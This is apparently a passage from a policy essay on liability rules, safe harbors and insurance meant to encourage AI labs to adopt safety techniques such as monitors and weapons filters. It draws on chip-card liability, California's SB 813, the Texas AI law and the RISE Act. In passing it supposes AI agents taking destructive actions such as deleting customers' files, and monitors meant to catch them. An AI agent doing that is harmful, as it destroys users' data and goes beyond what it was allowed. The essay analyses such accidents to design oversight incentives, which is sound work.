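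The networks also charged some companies that weren't to blame for the delay. Two small Florida retailers sued in 2016, saying they had bought chip readers but had to absorb fraud losses while waiting for the networks to certify the equipment. Visa then stopped banks from passing on counterfeit losses of less than $25. Petrol stations, whose pumps were expensive to convert, got extensions until 2021.

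Labs and their customers could use similar contracts for AI agents. If a lab offers a monitor that catches destructive actions and the customer turns it off, the customer would pay for any files the agent deletes. If the lab never offered a monitor, the lab would pay. As with chip cards, losses would be fairly frequent, and each would be easy to trace to a particular transaction.

This approach would work less well for biological weapons, because there may never be an attack whose losses can be assigned, and attackers can switch to an unfiltered model, just as card fraudsters moved online. It also works better for mature techniques. European shops and banks had used chip cards for years before the American deadline, so others had already paid for much of the debugging.

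### What happened to the AI bills

California came close to giving labs a strong safe harbor. An early version of SB 813 would have let private organizations certify AI developers, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). If a certified developer's model hurt someone, courts would have presumed the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

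Legislators dropped the presumption as they rewrote the bill, according to the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The final version passed the Assembly 67 to 6 and the Senate 39 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9, 2026. The law gives a state agency until January 2028 to take steps toward selecting and regulating independent verification organizations. Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks* describes the arrangement as voluntary. Newsom also signed AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

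A lab that pays for verification could presumably show the result to a jury, but it gets no automatic protection. That seems fair while nobody agrees on a good test. Thorough checking is also expensive. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that one METR investigation, into a hack of the AI company Hugging Face, used $400,000 in AI computing credits that OpenAI paid for.

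| Measure | Effect on developers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | Voluntary verification, without the early draft's presumption of reasonable care | Signed in September 2026 |
| Texas's AI law | A defense for violations that a company finds itself, and a sandbox | In force since January 2026 |
| Federal RISE Act | Immunity from some lawsuits in return for published documents | Introduced in June 2025, not passed |
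| House draft on AI harms | Makes it easier to sue developers | Draft |

The Texas law forbids companies to develop AI for certain harmful purposes, such as encouraging self-harm. A company has a defense if it discovers a violation through its own adversarial testing, or through an internal review while following a recognized risk-management framework. This defense gives labs a legal reason to look for faults, but it has little effect on the choice of a weapons filter because the law's prohibitions are mostly about what a developer intended. The law also sets up a sandbox that lasts up to 36 months. Companies in the sandbox report every quarter, and the attorney general can't punish them for breaking rules the state has waived.

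Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect AI developers from liability when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their systems and a client suffers harm. The developer would have to publish documents that explain how the system works, what its limits are and how it should behave, and update them within 30 days of finding a new kind of failure. Developers would lose the protection if they acted recklessly or committed fraud or willful misconduct. The bill sets no standard for how safe the system must be. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first.

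Other members of Congress want to increase liability. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has circulated a draft that would make it easier for people to sue AI developers. Democrats are about to control both houses, so a broad federal safe harbor looks less likely than it did in 2025.

### What insurers will cover

Insurance can reward safer companies with lower premiums, as the nuclear utilities' insurer did using INPO's grades. But many insurers have so far preferred not to cover AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business policies. The insurer W.R. Berkley had already drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. A business whose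 policy contains such an exclusion has to bear the excluded losses itself or persuade its AI supplier to accept them.

Specialists sell some insurance against AI failures. Since 2018, the German reinsurer Munich Re has offered cover that pays if an AI system falls short of a promised standard of performance. Armilla, a Canadian company that works with insurers at Lloyd's of London, introduced a policy in 2025 for losses caused when chatbots and other AI tools malfunction. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines insurance for AI agents with its own safety standard and has independent testers check whether the agents meet it.

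These policies mostly protect businesses that use AI or build products with it. Frontier labs need far more cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources said the amount was much lower. OpenAI and Anthropic were also considering whether to set aside investors' money for legal claims.

Even with a $300 million policy, an insurance discount would cover little of the cost of running a weapons filter. If a filter halved the risk of an attack from one every 20 years to one every 40, the yearly chance would fall by 2.5 percentage points. That would save an insurer with a $300 million limit an average of $7.5 million a year. Passing on the full saving as a premium discount would cover less than a tenth of the filter's $100 million running cost. If the attack did $10 billion in damage, the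 filter would prevent an average of $250 million in harm a year, but nearly all of that benefit would go to people outside the insurance contract.

Insurers have no claims record from which to price an untried technique, so the first adopter may get no discount, while later adopters benefit from the record it creates. An insurer could instead offer the first adopter a rebate, equal to the discount it missed, if the technique has reduced claims after two years. This would work best for frequent losses, such as damage that AI agents do to customers' files, because two years would produce enough claims to compare.

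### Who loses when a lab is safe from lawsuits?

The main danger of a safe harbor is that a lab can qualify by producing documents while the people it harms lose their right to compensation. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. Its companion article, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), points out that tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know are still very hard to build. If a safe harbor relies on unreliable tests, a lab could gain protection by passing them even though the results provide little information about its model.

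An invented example shows how the rules divide the losses. AI agents cause 50 accidents a year under ordinary monitoring and 20 under a new monitor, and each accident costs $1 million.

| Rule | Lab with ordinary monitoring pays | Lab with the new monitor pays | Victims' uncompensated losses, ordinary monitoring | Victims' uncompensated losses, new monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts excuse whatever is customary | 0 | $20 million | $50 million | 0 |
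| Safe harbor for the new monitor, custom still excused | 0 | 0 | $50 million | $20 million |
| Labs pay for accidents the new monitor would have prevented | $30 million | 0 | $20 million | $20 million |
| Labs pay for every accident | $50 million | $20 million | 0 | 0 |

The safe harbor removes the penalty for going first, but if the new monitor costs $10 million a year, the lab still saves money by keeping the old one. Under either of the last two rules, adopting the monitor saves the lab $30 million in damages, so it is worth the cost. A safe harbor therefore helps most when a lab wants to use a technique but is holding back for fear of lawsuits. As the two-lab game showed, it may not be enough for a lab that fears losing customers. Labs that send routine safety findings through their lawyers, or avoid writing them down, show the kind of fear that a safe harbor could relieve.

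Legal protection should cover only the liability that deters labs from trying a new technique. Waiving fines and punitive damages for an honest trial costs victims much less than blocking their claims for compensation. If legislators block those claims, someone else should compensate the victims. American law largely shields makers of childhood vaccines from lawsuits, but a federal program has paid more than $5 billion to people with vaccine injuries and their lawyers. The program is funded by a tax on each dose of 75 cents per disease the vaccine prevents. For the lab with the $10 billion inference bill, a 0.2% levy on that bill would raise the $20 million needed to compensate victims of accidents the new monitor misses.

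Expiry dates keep a safe harbor from protecting an outdated technique. Several SAFETY Act approvals from 2026 last until 2031, which is too long for AI. Anthropic, for example, replaced its first classifiers with a much cheaper design within about a year. Twelve months would be more reasonable, with a new application whenever the lab makes a major change to the model or the safeguard.

The lab should also have to report accidents, near misses and successful attacks, and share its fixes with other labs. The public is giving up some legal protection, so it should learn what the trial found. A lab that conceals a serious fault should lose its liability protection for every accident that happens after it learned of the fault.

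A lab should also lose the protection if it acts recklessly, even after approval, which the SAFETY Act's certification largely does not address. A lab that keeps using a monitor after learning that it misses most destructive actions is no longer running an honest trial.

Legislators can tell that the standard is too weak if almost every applicant qualifies, or if most applications are for techniques labs were already using. Accident reports are a more direct check. If protected labs have as many accidents per million tasks as unprotected ones, the safe harbor is saving them money without making anyone safer, and the legislature should let it expire.
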